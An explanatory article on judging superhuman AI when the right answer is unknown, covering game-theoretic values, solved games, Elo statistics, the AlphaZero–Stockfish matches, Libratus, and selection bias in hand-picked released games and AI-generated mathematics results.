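# How to judge superhuman or perfect AI performance when the right answer is unknown

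## What do "superhuman", "perfect" and "solved" mean?

Testing a computer program usually means comparing its answers with the right ones, which researchers call the ground truth. This method fails once a program is better at its task than anyone who could grade it. Chess programs reached that point long ago, and programs for Go and some forms of poker have reached it since. Such a program can beat every available opponent and still make mistakes that no opponent or expert is good enough to exploit or notice. Board games are useful for studying this problem because their rules define exactly what a mistake is, and people have completely worked out the right answers to some of them.

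Three different claims are often confused. A program is superhuman if it does better than a stated group of people at a stated task under stated conditions, so changing the people or the time limit can change the verdict. A program is perfect if it makes no errors, regardless of how well people do. A program is proved perfect if somebody has an argument or a finished computation showing that it makes no errors. Such a proof adds to what people know about the program without changing the moves it plays.

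The three terms are not interchangeable. Any attentive adult can play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a perfect tic-tac-toe program is not superhuman. Chess programs are superhuman, but *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) points out that even programs far stronger than the best players cannot guarantee that they have found the best move. People have confused these claims since the early days of the field. Checkers was not solved until 2007, but Arthur Samuel's program, which improved by learning, won a single game against a human master around 1959. *Searching for Solutions in Games and Artificial Intelligence* (Allis, 1994) recounts that many people then concluded that a machine had reached master level, and some believed that checkers itself had been "solved".

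### Value and error, worked by hand

A game tree shows every way a game can go. Each position is a point, each legal move is a branch to the next position, and the branches end in finished games. In 1913 Ernst Zermelo proved a result about finite games between two opposed players, with no chance and no hidden information. If neither player has a way to force a win, then each has a way to avoid losing. Every position in such a game therefore has a game-theoretic value, even if nobody can compute it. This value is the result if both sides play without error from that position.

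The rules give the value of every finished game, and the computation works backward from there. Each earlier position takes the value of the move that is best for the player whose turn it is. In the tic-tac-toe position below, it is O's turn, and the numbers mark the empty squares.

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | O | 6 |
| 7 | 8 | X |

O has six legal moves. Reflecting the board across either diagonal leaves the position unchanged, so the four edge squares are equivalent to one another, and so are the two empty corners. That leaves only two moves to examine.

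Suppose O takes corner 3. O then threatens to complete the diagonal at 7, so X has to block there. X now holds three corners and threatens to win at both 4, in the left column, and 8, in the bottom row. O can block only one of these squares, so X wins.

If O takes edge 2 instead, threatening 8, X blocks at 8 and threatens 7. O blocks at 7 and threatens 3, X blocks at 3 and threatens 6, and O blocks at 6. X then fills the last square, 4, and the game is a draw. Every block was forced, since a player who moved elsewhere would have lost on the next turn. Because the corner move loses and the edge move draws, the value of the position for O is the better result, a draw.

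Let v be the value of a position to the player about to move: +1 for a forced win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a forced loss. One side's gain is the other's loss, so a position worth v to X is worth −v to O. A move is correct when −v(position after the move) = v(position before it). *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (Garrido Merchán, 2026) describes this condition as giving nothing away. The edge move is correct because it leaves X with a position worth 0, so O stays at 0. The corner move is incorrect because it leaves X with a position worth +1, so O drops from 0 to −1.

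Anderson and colleagues define an error as a move that lowers the position's value for the player who makes it. Every position offers at least one move that is not an error, because the position's value is defined as the best result that some move can preserve. A player whose position is already lost cannot make an error, because the value cannot get any worse. The three researchers therefore excluded lost positions when they counted errors in millions of recorded chess positions.

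The definition takes no account of what the opponent is likely to do. In the example the losing corner move carries an immediate threat, and against a distracted child it may well win the game. It is an error all the same. In the other direction, two moves may both keep a draw although one of them sets the opponent a much harder problem. Anderson and colleagues mention a "softer" notion of a blunder that would count the difference, and set it aside. Perfect play, in the sense of never worsening the value, is therefore a narrower thing than getting the best results. A perfect player that picks at random among drawing moves can score worse against beginners than a flawed one with a taste for traps. (Poker, with its hidden cards and its luck, needs a different yardstick, called exploitability: how much a fixed strategy loses on average to the opponent best suited to beat it.)

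### What it takes to solve a game

In September 2026 Elon Musk wrote that "chess will be fully solved one day". Dornbusch (2026), in *Elon Musk affirme que les échecs seront « entièrement résolus »*, replied that "solved" has a strict sense in game theory and a looser everyday sense, which is only that somebody has found an answer. The word has at least three strict senses, which Allis distinguished and named.

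A game is ultra-weakly solved when somebody has established the value of its starting position, even if nobody knows a strategy that achieves it. In Hex, for example, two players place stones on a diamond-shaped board, each trying to connect a different pair of opposite sides. The game cannot end in a draw, and an extra stone never hurts its owner. Suppose the second player had a winning strategy. The first player could then place a stone anywhere and follow the same strategy as if moving second. Both players would win, which is impossible, so the first player must have a winning strategy. This argument establishes the result without identifying a single winning move, so a program could not use it to play the game.

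A game is weakly solved when someone has found a strategy for each side that secures at least the value of the starting position against any opponent. Checkers and Othello, both draws with perfect play, are weakly solved. A program can follow a weak solution and still make errors. Allis gives the example of a tic-tac-toe player who draws every game, even when the opponent blunders and offers a win. This player meets the definition, but makes an error each time it turns a won position into a draw. If one side can force a win, a weak solution doesn't require any skill from a program playing the other side, because the value it has to secure is a loss.

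A strong solution closes these gaps by supplying a strategy that obtains the value from every legal position, however the players reached it. Tic-tac-toe has one, and so do chess endings with few pieces. Anyone with a strong solution can grade another player move by move. Garrido Merchán did this in six games for small neural networks whose weights a language model had written out by hand. The check covered each network at every position that can arise, as many as 104,399 in one game, so it established that those networks play perfectly without estimating from a sample.

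For the weak and strong levels, Allis required the strategy to run on reasonable resources, by which he meant roughly a current computer and a few minutes per move. This condition is vague but necessary. Without it, chess would already count as solved, because it is easy to write a program that searches the whole tree, even though the search would never finish in practice.

A program can play very well without being close to a solution, and Müller (2023) explains why in *Solution Methods for Two Player Games*. A program that only has to play can look at a few sensible moves for each side. A program that has to prove something may settle on one good move for the side it is defending, but it must answer every move of the other side, including the absurd ones. Musk also wrote in his post that very few chess moves are "not utterly stupid". That is true, and it helps a player enormously, but a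 proof still has to refute the stupid moves.

If a chess game has roughly 30 legal moves in each position and lasts 80 moves, counting both sides, the full tree has 30^80, or about 10^118, lines of play. A proof for one side needs only one move at each of that side's 40 turns but must cover every reply, which leaves 30^40, or about 10^59, lines. Many lines reach the same positions, which reduces the work further, but chess still has about 5 × 10^44 positions. By 2009, a program called MIGOS had solved Go on the 5×5 board and most rectangular boards of up to 30 points, while the standard board has 361. *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (2026) notes that nobody can reproduce the published values from public material, so even these small-board results have been taken on trust.

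### What a rating measures

With no solution available, the usual evidence of strength is a rating. The Elo system, which the physicist Arpad Elo designed for chess players, turns results into numbers whose differences predict future results. Count a win as 1 point, a draw as half a point and a loss as 0. If one player's rating exceeds the other's by D, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

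A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−0.25)), or 64%. A lead of 200 gives about 76%, and a lead of 400 about 91%. The formula does not separate wins from draws, so 76% might mean 76 wins and 24 losses in a hundred games, or 52 wins and 48 draws.

The formula uses only the rating difference D, so adding a thousand points to everybody's rating would change no prediction. The scale therefore has no natural zero and no maximum that corresponds to perfect play. FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, calls the scale "arbitrary" in its rating regulations. The formula also gives no finite rating difference for a player who wins every game, which is the case that matters most here. Solved for D, it gives D = 400 × log10(p/(1 − p)) for a player who scores a fraction p, and the result grows without limit as p approaches 1. The FIDE regulations describe the difference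 for a player with a perfect score as "necessarily indeterminate" and enter a notional 800. Winning every game thus shows that a player is far above the opponents, but not how far.

You can't tell from ratings alone how close players are to perfect play. In one imaginary tic-tac-toe club, every member plays perfectly and every game is a draw. In another, every member moves at random and, over many games with turns at going first, scores half the points. Both clubs end up with the same rating list, in which everyone is equal. Estimating the distance from perfect play requires something more, such as positions with known values or an assumption about how errors become rarer as players improve.

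### One loss against any number of wins

Only a player's own moves can lower the value of the game for that player. The opponent's moves either leave the value unchanged or, if they are errors, raise it. So if a program starts from a position whose value is a draw and loses, at least one of its moves must have been an error. A single such game shows that the program isn't perfect, even if nobody finds the bad move.

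Winning does not prove that the winner played perfectly. A win from a drawn position proves that the loser erred, because the position's value for the loser fell from a draw to a loss. The winner may have erred too, as did the tic-tac-toe player who took the corner and beat a distracted child. A long run of wins can be excellent evidence that a program is superhuman, and it can make errors look rare in the kind of positions that came up. But a very strong, imperfect program can have the same unbroken record as a perfect one if its opponents fail to exploit its errors.

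We can show that a chess program is imperfect without knowing the value of the starting position, which nobody knows. If the program loses once with White and once with Black from that position, it must have made a mistake in at least one of the games. If the position is a draw, it made a mistake in both. If White has a forced win, it made a mistake in the game it lost as White, and if Black has one, in the game it lost as Black. This argument only works for games without luck. A perfect poker player still loses individual hands often, so one lost hand doesn't show that a player is imperfect.

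### Four ways to lack the right answer

The rules of chess determine the value of every position, but no computer can work out most of these values. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) starts from the assumption that a correct answer exists although nobody knows it, and treats forecasts of future events in the same way. Unlike the value of a chess position, the outcome of a forecast eventually becomes known, but we have to wait for it, and a single outcome is usually weak evidence of whether the forecast was good. If a forecaster gives an event a 90% chance and it doesn't happen, the forecast isn't refuted, since that should occur one time in ten. A single outcome can prove a forecast wrong only if the forecast was 0% or 100%, just as losing a drawn position proves that a chess program made a mistake. Judging any other forecaster requires a long record of forecasts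 and outcomes.

People sometimes dispute what the right answer is. Two doctors may read the same scan differently, and two people may disagree over whether a comment is abusive. Waiting can resolve some disputes, as when a biopsy settles a diagnosis, but not those over where to draw a line, such as what counts as abuse. Before anyone can score a system, someone has to decide whose labels to treat as the truth. A system that is better than the labellers will then lose marks when it is right and they are wrong.

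Research results are often hard to judge because checking them takes so long. A long mathematical proof is either valid or not, but a specialist may need weeks to find out which. If a system produces results faster than specialists can read them, most of its output goes unchecked, and its apparent accuracy depends on which results people chose to check.

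## What does a match result prove?

In December 2017 the chess program AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish 8 and lost none of them. AlphaZero had learned chess by playing against itself, starting from nothing but the rules. Its maker was DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Stockfish is an open-source program that had won the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), a tournament for chess programs. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, reported these results:

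| AlphaZero's colour | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Black | 3 | 47 | 0 |

Stockfish lost with both colours, which proves without any statistics that it is not perfect. At least 28 of its games contain an error. If the starting position is a draw, it made an error in each of the 28 games it lost. If one side can force a win from the start, it made an error in all 50 games it played with that side, since it won none of them.

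AlphaZero's record is compatible with perfect play only if the starting position is a draw. If White can force a win, AlphaZero missed it in 25 games, and if Black can, AlphaZero missed it in 47. Most experts believe that chess is a draw, so the match doesn't settle whether AlphaZero played perfectly. It is better evidence of how much stronger AlphaZero was than Stockfish.

### From a score to a rating difference

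With half a point for each draw, AlphaZero scored 28 + 36 = 64 points out of 100, or 0.64 per game. The Elo formula turns this into a rating difference:

D = 400 × log10(0.64/0.36) ≈ 100 points.

ChessBase (2017), a chess news site, put the difference at about 130 points, but that would take a score of 68%.

Another hundred games would probably have given a slightly different score. To estimate how different, start with the variance, which is the average squared distance between the result of a single game and the mean score. AlphaZero's wins lie 0.36 above the mean and its draws 0.14 below it, so the variance is

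0.28 × 0.36² + 0.72 × 0.14² = 0.0504.

The standard deviation, 0.224, is the typical distance of one game's score from the mean. Dividing it by 10, the square root of the number of games, gives a standard error of about 0.022. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the mean, from 0.596 to 0.684. The Elo formula converts these two scores to leads of 67 and 134 points. If the games were independent, intervals calculated this way would contain the true value in about 95 matches out of 100. Luck is unlikely to explain AlphaZero's lead, because its score of 0.64 is more than six standard errors above an even score of 0.5.

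Draws make the interval narrower. If s is the score and d the share of draws, the variance can be written as

s(1 − s) − d/4.

Draws reduce the standard error because a draw is worth half a point, close to the mean score of two well-matched players, while wins and losses are far from it. If AlphaZero had won 64 games and lost 36, its score and estimated lead would have been the same, but the standard error would have risen to 0.048 and the interval would have been wider, from 32 to 176 Elo points.

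Draws also pull every score toward 50%, which shrinks rating differences. Silver and colleagues note that the many draws in top-level chess compress the Elo scale compared with Go or shogi (Japanese chess). Two programs that usually draw may therefore be only 100 points apart even though one makes mistakes much more often than the other.

### The objections and the second match

The interval accounts for luck under the conditions of the match, and many people objected to those conditions. DeepMind gave each program one minute per move. It ran Stockfish with 64 parallel search threads and a 1-gigabyte hash table, which stores positions the program has already examined so that it doesn't have to search them again.

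Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, called the match results "not particularly meaningful" in a comment that also appears in rajma420's forum thread *AlphaZero is a hoax.... (READ)*. Stockfish's developers had put a lot of work into making it spend extra time on critical moves, and a fixed minute per move made that work useless. The version used was a year old, the hash table was far too small for the number of threads, and nobody had tested Stockfish much with so many threads. Romstad expected many more draws under normal conditions. ChessBase added that Stockfish had played without its opening book (a store of prepared first moves) and without endgame tablebases, which give the exact value of positions with few pieces. In The Register's *Checkmate*, Jose Camacho Collados, an AI researcher and international chess master, said he thought the hardware was unequal and pointed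 out that DeepMind had not released its code.

DeepMind ran a second match of 1,000 games in 2018 and published it in *Science* with several extra tests. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues) describes the tests, and the Chessprogramming wiki's *AlphaZero* page lists Stockfish's settings.

| Objection in 2017 | Conditions in 2018 |
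|---|---|
| One minute per move | Three hours per game, plus 15 seconds per move |
| 1 GB hash table and 64 threads | 32 GB and 44 threads on 44 processor cores, as in the TCEC final |
| No endgame tablebases | Tablebases for up to six pieces |
| No opening book | An extra match against Stockfish with a strong book |
| Year-old version | An extra match against the newest version as of 13 January 2018 |
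| Unequal hardware | Still different: AlphaZero also had four TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks |

AlphaZero won 155 games of the main match, drew 839 and lost 6. The same steps as before give

score = (155 + 419.5)/1,000 = 0.5745

variance = 0.5745 × 0.4255 − 0.839/4 = 0.0347

standard error = √(0.0347/1,000) = 0.0059.

The 95% interval for the score is 0.563 to 0.586. AlphaZero led by about 52 rating points, with an interval of 44 to 60. The standard error is almost four times smaller than in 2017. Playing ten times as many games accounts for a factor of 3.2, and the larger share of draws accounts for the rest.

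AlphaZero was still clearly ahead, but its lead was only about half as large, and the two intervals do not overlap. Romstad was right about the draws, which rose from 72% to 84%. DeepMind changed the conditions all at once and also used an updated AlphaZero (Pete, 2018, *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match*), so nobody can say how much each objection mattered. The 2017 interval was a fair measure of luck in that year's match, but it did not predict what would happen with other settings.

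The extra tests answered several objections. According to Pete, AlphaZero's results against the newer Stockfish were almost the same as against the old one. Silver and colleagues also cut AlphaZero's thinking time while leaving Stockfish with the full three hours. AlphaZero still won with a tenth of the time, when it examined about one position for every 10,000 that Stockfish did. McGourty (2018) noted in *AlphaZero really is that good* that it fell behind with a thirtieth of the time.

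The time handicap also helps with the question of whether AlphaZero won because of its hardware, which DeepMind could not settle directly. Stockfish cannot use TPUs, and AlphaZero needs them or something similar, so DeepMind ran each program on the hardware it was designed for. Silver and colleagues compare the speed of one TPU to that of a Titan V, a high-end graphics card, but warn that the two are not directly comparable. One could equalise the machines' price or power consumption, but each choice would give a different match. However, running AlphaZero on a machine ten times slower should have much the same effect as giving it a tenth of the time, and it won under that handicap, so a hardware advantage would have to be larger than tenfold to explain the result.

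Outsiders could not repeat the match with their own settings. Matthew Lai, a member of the AlphaZero team, explained on a computer-chess forum that releasing the program would take a lot of work because it was tied to Google's systems. He pointed to the published algorithms, which others could use to build a similar program (IanO, jp and matthewlai, 2018, *Alphazero news*). DeepMind released 210 of the new games, ChessBase reported. None came from the match against the opening book. In 2017, DeepMind had released only ten games, all of them AlphaZero wins. Stockfish 10 had also just come out, and McGourty thought it might do better.

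### Results by opening

A program that always starts from the initial position can steer toward the kinds of game it plays well. In 2017 DeepMind also started games from the 12 openings that people play most often, and AlphaZero played 50 games as each colour from each opening. The table gives AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses, in that order, as Silver and colleagues reported them.

| Opening | AlphaZero as White | AlphaZero as Black |
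|---|---|---|
| English Opening | 20–30–0 | 8–40–2 |
| Queen's Gambit | 16–34–0 | 1–47–2 |
| Queen's Pawn Game (2.Nf3) | 24–26–0 | 3–47–0 |
| Queen's Pawn Game (2.c4 e6) | 17–33–0 | 5–44–1 |
| King's Indian Defence | 16–34–0 | 0–48–2 |
| French Defence | 39–11–0 | 4–46–0 |
| Sicilian Defence (2...d6) | 17–32–1 | 4–43–3 |
| Sicilian Defence (2...Nc6) | 11–39–0 | 3–46–1 |
| Sicilian Defence (2...e6) | 17–31–2 | 3–40–7 |
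| Ruy Lopez | 27–22–1 | 6–44–0 |
| Caro-Kann Defence | 25–25–0 | 4–45–1 |
| Réti Opening | 13–36–1 | 7–43–0 |
| All twelve | 242–353–5 | 48–533–19 |

AlphaZero beat Stockfish in every opening when its results as White and Black are combined. As Black, however, it lost more games than it won in three openings: the Queen's Gambit, the King's Indian (really the Grünfeld Defence, according to ChessBase) and the Sicilian with 2...e6. These results are weak evidence that it plays those openings badly. The worst result, three wins and seven losses, rests on only ten decisive games. If each side were equally likely to win a decisive game, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in three. Black is also harder to play in practice, so it is fairer to compare AlphaZero with Stockfish as Black in the same opening, where Stockfish won two games and lost 17.

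The Sicilian games do prove that AlphaZero was imperfect, because it lost from both sides of the same position, twice as White and seven times as Black. If the position is a draw, AlphaZero made an error in at least the nine games it lost, and if one side can force a win, it made errors in more than nine of the hundred games.

AlphaZero lost 24 of 1,200 games (2%) across all 12 openings, which is consistent with its unbeaten record in the main match. A player who loses 2% of games has about a 13% chance of playing 100 games without a loss (0.98^100).

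For the 2018 paper, DeepMind played 400 games from each of the 12 openings. It also played 100 from each of the 50 positions in the 2016 TCEC final, according to the match conditions quoted in Chess for All Ages' *AlphaZero Match Conditions* (2019). AlphaZero won the TCEC match too, though Silver and colleagues say both programs lost more often because many of its positions favour one side. Openings like these can hide a difference in strength. In *Alphazero news*, Lai, posting as matthewlai (2018), gave the extreme example of openings that one side wins 95% of the time. When the players swap colours, each wins about half the games, even if one is far stronger.

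DeepMind released 100 of the 5,000 games in AlphaZero's match played from TCEC positions. AlphaZero won 17 of them, drew 75 and lost 8. That is a lead of 31 Elo points, with a 95% interval from −2 to 66, so these games alone would not show that AlphaZero was stronger.

Unexpectedly, both engines won more often when the opening book was used. Another participant in the discussion with matthewlai estimated from the published charts that, when Stockfish played White, its wins rose from about 1% of games without the book to 9% with it, while AlphaZero's rose from about 4% to 18%. AlphaZero's average score hardly changed, although its losses became several times more common. AlphaZero also chose some of its opening moves at random in this match, which Silver and colleagues say made it lose some games, so the book may not explain the whole change.

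### Repeated games

DeepMind used the random moves to avoid repeated games. A program is deterministic if it always plays the same move in the same position. Two deterministic programs that start from the same position with the same colours therefore play the same game every time. In the discussion with matthewlai, forum participant Kai Laskos described how this could make a match result misleading. Suppose AlphaZero wins its one possible game as White and draws its one possible game as Black. It scores 1.5 out of 2, and after 2,000 games it has scored 1,500 out of 2,000. The usual formula then gives a lead of 191 points with an interval of only 181 to 201, although the games after the second added no information.

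The formula assumes that the games are independent. Copied games violate this assumption, as do near-copies to a lesser degree. If the 1,000 games of 2018 had been 250 different games, each played four times, the standard error would have been twice as large and the interval would have been about 36 to 69 points. Playing more copies reduces the calculated error but not the error that comes from testing too few kinds of position.

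AlphaZero and Stockfish were not fully deterministic, but they were close enough that some of their games overlapped. During matches, AlphaZero plays the move that its search examined most often. Small differences in the timing of Stockfish's threads can change its choice, so games that begin the same way can still diverge. Among the ten games that Silver and colleagues published in 2017, two reach the same position after White's 16th move, and a third matches them through White's 11th.

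Lai replied that DeepMind did not usually get identical games, but that diversity is surprisingly hard to measure. Two games may reach the same position by different move orders, or differ only in the placement of an irrelevant piece. Laskos trusted only the match that started from TCEC positions, arguing that variety from AlphaZero's own random choices would still keep the games close to the lines it knew best. Lai thought this made no sense, because a player that sometimes avoids its preferred move is handicapping itself.

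The best evidence that repeated games don't explain AlphaZero's lead is that its scores from different sets of openings were similar. One participant read them off the published charts as about 57.5% from the initial position, 59.5% from the popular human openings and 57% from the TCEC positions. If the lead had come from a few repeated wins, it should have shrunk when the openings changed. The true interval for the main match is still probably wider than 44 to 60 points.

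### How many errors can an unbeaten record hide?

A program that loses none of 100 games may still have a loss rate above zero. If it loses each game with probability p, it stays unbeaten for 100 independent games with probability (1 − p)^100. For p = 3%, this is about 5%. AlphaZero's unbeaten 100-game match in 2017 is therefore reasonably consistent with a loss rate below about 3%, but would be surprising if the rate were much higher. As a rule of thumb, a program unbeaten in n games could plausibly have a loss rate of up to about 3/n. Repeated games don't count, so if the match had contained only 20 distinct games, the limit would be about 14%.

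The error rate can be much higher than the loss rate, because an error costs the game only if the opponent takes advantage of it. Assume that the starting position is a draw, and call an error serious if it leaves the player in a lost position. Then

share of games lost = share of games with a serious error × chance that the opponent punishes it.

To punish an error, the opponent has to find a winning reply and then keep the winning position until the game ends. If the AI loses at most 3% of its games, its possible error rate depends on how often the opponent does both.

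| Chance that the opponent punishes a serious error | Largest share of games that could contain one |
|---|---|
| 100% | 3% |
| 50% | 6% |
| 20% | 15% |
| 5% | 60% |
| 3% or less | 100% |

If an opponent punished only one serious error in twenty, AlphaZero could thus have made such errors in 60% of its games. The 5% is only an illustration, and nobody knows the real figure for Stockfish, because calculating it would require a list of AlphaZero's errors, including the unpunished ones. The figure probably varies with the kind of error. Lai, writing as matthewlai, said that AlphaZero often lost to brilliant tactics that it missed because it had not searched enough positions. Stockfish examines about a thousand times as many positions per second, so it is good at catching such mistakes. But both programs might miss a strategic mistake that takes fifty quiet moves to exploit.

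The longer match gives a better estimate of the loss rate. Six losses in 1,000 games is 0.6%, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.2% to 1.3%. If Stockfish punished 5% of serious errors, AlphaZero made a serious error in about 12% of its games, or up to 26% at the top of the interval. Even a million more games against Stockfish would only narrow the range for the loss rate, without showing how many errors Stockfish misses. Estimating that requires a better opponent, positions whose values are known, or an assumption about how errors become rarer with strength, as in attempts to estimate a perfect player's rating.

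Some errors never show up as losses. If Stockfish blundered into a lost position and AlphaZero then failed to win, the game counts as one of the 839 draws.

### Luck in poker

In poker, the luck of the cards can also hide a large difference in skill. In January 2017 Libratus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University, played 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against four professionals. It won by 147 mbb/g, or 147 thousandths of a big blind (the larger forced bet) per hand. Brown and Sandholm's significance test implies a standard error of about 40 mbb/g, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 70 to 225. After only 1,000 hands the standard error would have been about 440, three times the size of the lead. The organisers had already removed some of the luck by dealing each hand twice, with a professional holding one side's cards at one table and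 Libratus holding them at the other. AIVAT, a method developed by Neil Burch and colleagues, can remove much more. Whenever a card is dealt, AIVAT estimates how much it helped a player compared with the average card that could have been dealt, and subtracts the difference from that player's winnings. It makes a similar correction for the program's own random choices, whose probabilities are known. The corrections average out to zero, so poor estimates make the method less effective but do not favour either player. In a match between people and another poker program, AIVAT cut the standard deviation by 85%. Since the number of hands needed grows with the square of the standard deviation, the same conclusion would have needed only about one forty-fourth as many hands (0.15² ≈ 1/44).

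## What can a hand-picked set of results show?

DeepMind released ten games from the 2017 match, and AlphaZero won all of them, although it had won only 28 of the 100 games and drawn the other 72. There are 17,310,309,456,440 ways to choose ten games from 100, and 13,123,110 of them contain only wins. If someone had picked the games at random, the chance of ten wins would have been

13,123,110 / 17,310,309,456,440 ≈ 0.00000076,

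or about one in 1.3 million. DeepMind must have chosen the games because AlphaZero won them, a practice called selection on the outcome.

A set chosen this way carries no information about how often the program wins. Imagine two players who face the same opponent:

| Player | Won | Drawn | Lost | Score | Elo difference from the opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 28 | 72 | 0 | 64% | +100 |
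| B | 30 | 470 | 500 | 26.5% | −177 |

Player B is far weaker than player A, but both can publish ten wins. Those wins are evidence for A over B only if A is more likely to publish them, and a player who publishes only wins is certain to show ten, whether it is A or B. If each player had instead picked ten games at random, A would have been more than six billion times as likely as B to show ten wins. The same games can therefore be strong evidence or none, depending on how the player chose them.

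Hand-picked examples can prove that a system can do something, but not how often it does it. In *Truth From Zero?* (2017), Ken Regan, a computer scientist who builds statistical tests for cheating in chess, described two of AlphaZero's moves in the released games as "ethereal". One game can show that AlphaZero is able to find such a move. Readers had to use the match totals, which DeepMind also published, to estimate how often it wins.

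A hand-picked result shows that a system can do something only if luck alone is very unlikely to produce that result. A player who moves at random will practically never beat Stockfish, so even a single win is evidence of skill, whereas a single win in poker may be luck. Over 1,000 hands of the Libratus match, the standard error was about 440 mbb/g. If two equally good players played 120,000 hands with the same variance, and one of them published only the best of the 120 blocks of 1,000 hands, that block would typically show a win rate of about 1,100 mbb/g, more than seven times Libratus's actual lead.

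### Regan's analysis of the ten games

Regan ran the ten games through a screening test and gave the results in the comments under the article. Two chess programs, Komodo 11.2 and a single-core Stockfish 8, acted as referees and spent five to seven hours on each game. Regan counted how often a player's move was the referee's first choice, and measured how much worse the player's moves were, on average, than that choice by the referee's evaluation. Chess programs express these evaluations in pawns, so an error of 0.02 is a fiftieth of a pawn.

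| Referee | Player | Agreement with referee | Average error per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Komodo | AlphaZero | 59.5% | 0.019 |
| Komodo | Stockfish | 68.5% | 0.027 |
| Stockfish | AlphaZero | 57.2% | 0.023 |
| Stockfish | Stockfish | 72.1% | 0.024 |

AlphaZero's moves matched both referees' choices less often than Stockfish's did, yet its average error was lower by the referees' evaluations. The match rate partly measures how much a player resembles the referee, and the two versions of Stockfish resemble each other. AlphaZero's advantage in average error was 0.008 pawns per move according to Komodo, but only 0.001 according to Stockfish. Both referees also ran on much weaker hardware than the Stockfish they were judging, so some of the "errors" may have been good moves that they misjudged.

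Regan suggested that AlphaZero's lower error might simply reflect that it won all ten games. If AlphaZero made a serious error in them, its opponent failed to take advantage. The same test on player B's ten wins would probably make B look more accurate than an opponent who beat B 500 times.

The sample would have been too small even without this problem. Regan can also convert such measurements into an estimated rating, but with nine or ten games the uncertainty is typically 200 Elo points or more in each direction. The uncertainty is smaller for very strong players, but the method becomes worse at telling players apart above a rating of about 3100, and Regan's test assumed ratings of 3226 for Stockfish and 3326 for AlphaZero. Regan left the ten games out of the article because they were "just too few to reach any conclusions within 100 Elo", and AlphaZero's entire estimated lead was 100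 Elo.

More games would have reduced the uncertainty without removing the bias. If DeepMind had released all 28 wins, an uncertainty of 200 points would have fallen to about 120, but the estimate would still have described only how AlphaZero plays when it wins.

### The 2018 release

According to ChessBase, the 210 games that DeepMind released in 2018 included a selection by grandmaster Matthew Sadler of games he thought nobody should miss. These are useful for studying AlphaZero's style, but they have the same limitation as the ten games from 2017. The release also included a hundred games from TCEC positions. AlphaZero lost eight of them, so DeepMind cannot have picked them just for being wins.

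We can check whether those hundred games resemble the match they came from. AlphaZero scored 54.5% in them, with a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, compared with about 57% in the whole TCEC match. A random hundred could easily differ from the whole match by that much, and the difference makes AlphaZero look slightly worse. The hundred games could still be unrepresentative in other ways, but they pass this test, which the ten games of 2017 fail badly. Outsiders can make this comparison only because DeepMind published results for the games it kept back.

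On the computer-chess forum, matthewlai explained how the AlphaZero team chose its supplementary data, giving a personal opinion and not DeepMind's. The team and the journal's reviewers picked what they considered scientifically valuable and relevant to the paper, so "only data supporting our main claims have been included". "Supporting" could mean that the data were about those claims or that they favoured them. Selection biases a win rate only if the games are chosen by result. The eight losses suggest that DeepMind chose at least the TCEC games by subject. But the team left out the opening-book games, whose odd results other forum members wanted to investigate.

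Kai Laskos thought that the 12 popular openings heavily favoured AlphaZero, but Lai replied that DeepMind had chosen them only for their popularity. That choice doesn't depend on who won the match games, so the results give a fair estimate of how AlphaZero does in those openings, but not of how it does in unusual ones.

Lai hoped that Lc0, an open-source program based on AlphaZero's published methods, would soon be as strong as AlphaZero. Anyone can run Lc0 from the openings they choose and keep every game, so nobody has to rely on the games its developers selected.

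### Hand-picked theorems

AI companies now publish mathematical results in much the same way. In August 2026 OpenAI announced "a selection of ten results" on problems where no one had made progress for at least a decade. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, each came with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The proofs show that the model can solve such problems. But the programmer Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not disclosed how many other problems it had tried without success.

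In September theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mathstodon, passed on an unconfirmed rumour that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems. That would be a success rate of 2%. The announcement could have had the same wording if OpenAI had tried only 20 problems, a success rate of 50%.

Leaving out the failures also makes success look cheaper. OpenAI said the ten solutions cost roughly $2,000 to find, or $200 each. If the rumour is right and a failed attempt costs as much as a successful one, OpenAI spent about $100,000 to get ten results, or $10,000 each.

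In October OpenAI released a much larger set, with 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. This time it disclosed that it had given the model about 4,000 problems, as reported in TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The success rate depends on what counts as a success. The percentages in the table come from *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), which examined the release in its first week.

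| What counts as a success | Number of problems | Share of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A solution or some progress | 372 | 9.3% |
| A full solution | about 234 | 5.9% |
| A result with a complete Lean proof | about 156 | 3.9% |

The last row is a minimum, because OpenAI said it would add more Lean proofs as it obtained them.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. One contained a sign error, and the other two relied on a construction that the error had broken, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Even if this removed three problems from the list, the share with a solution or progress would only fall from 9.3% to 9.2%. Leech and colleagues counted another 14 papers that needed repairs, which they consider normal for research at this level. That makes 17 of 722 papers, or 2.4%, but this includes only the faulty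 papers people had found within a few days.

With 4,000 attempts, luck has little effect on the 9.3% success rate. If the problems were a random sample from some larger collection, the 95% interval would be about 8.4% to 10.2%. The choice of problems matters much more. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI had earlier announced a success rate of 45%. The model need not have become worse, since a different set of problems can easily have a different success rate. They also report that the model solved 90 of the 500 open problems that AI systems ranked as most important. If the ranking existed before the results did, the model succeeded on at least 18% of that list, however many of the 500 it attempted.

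### Known attempts and checkable answers

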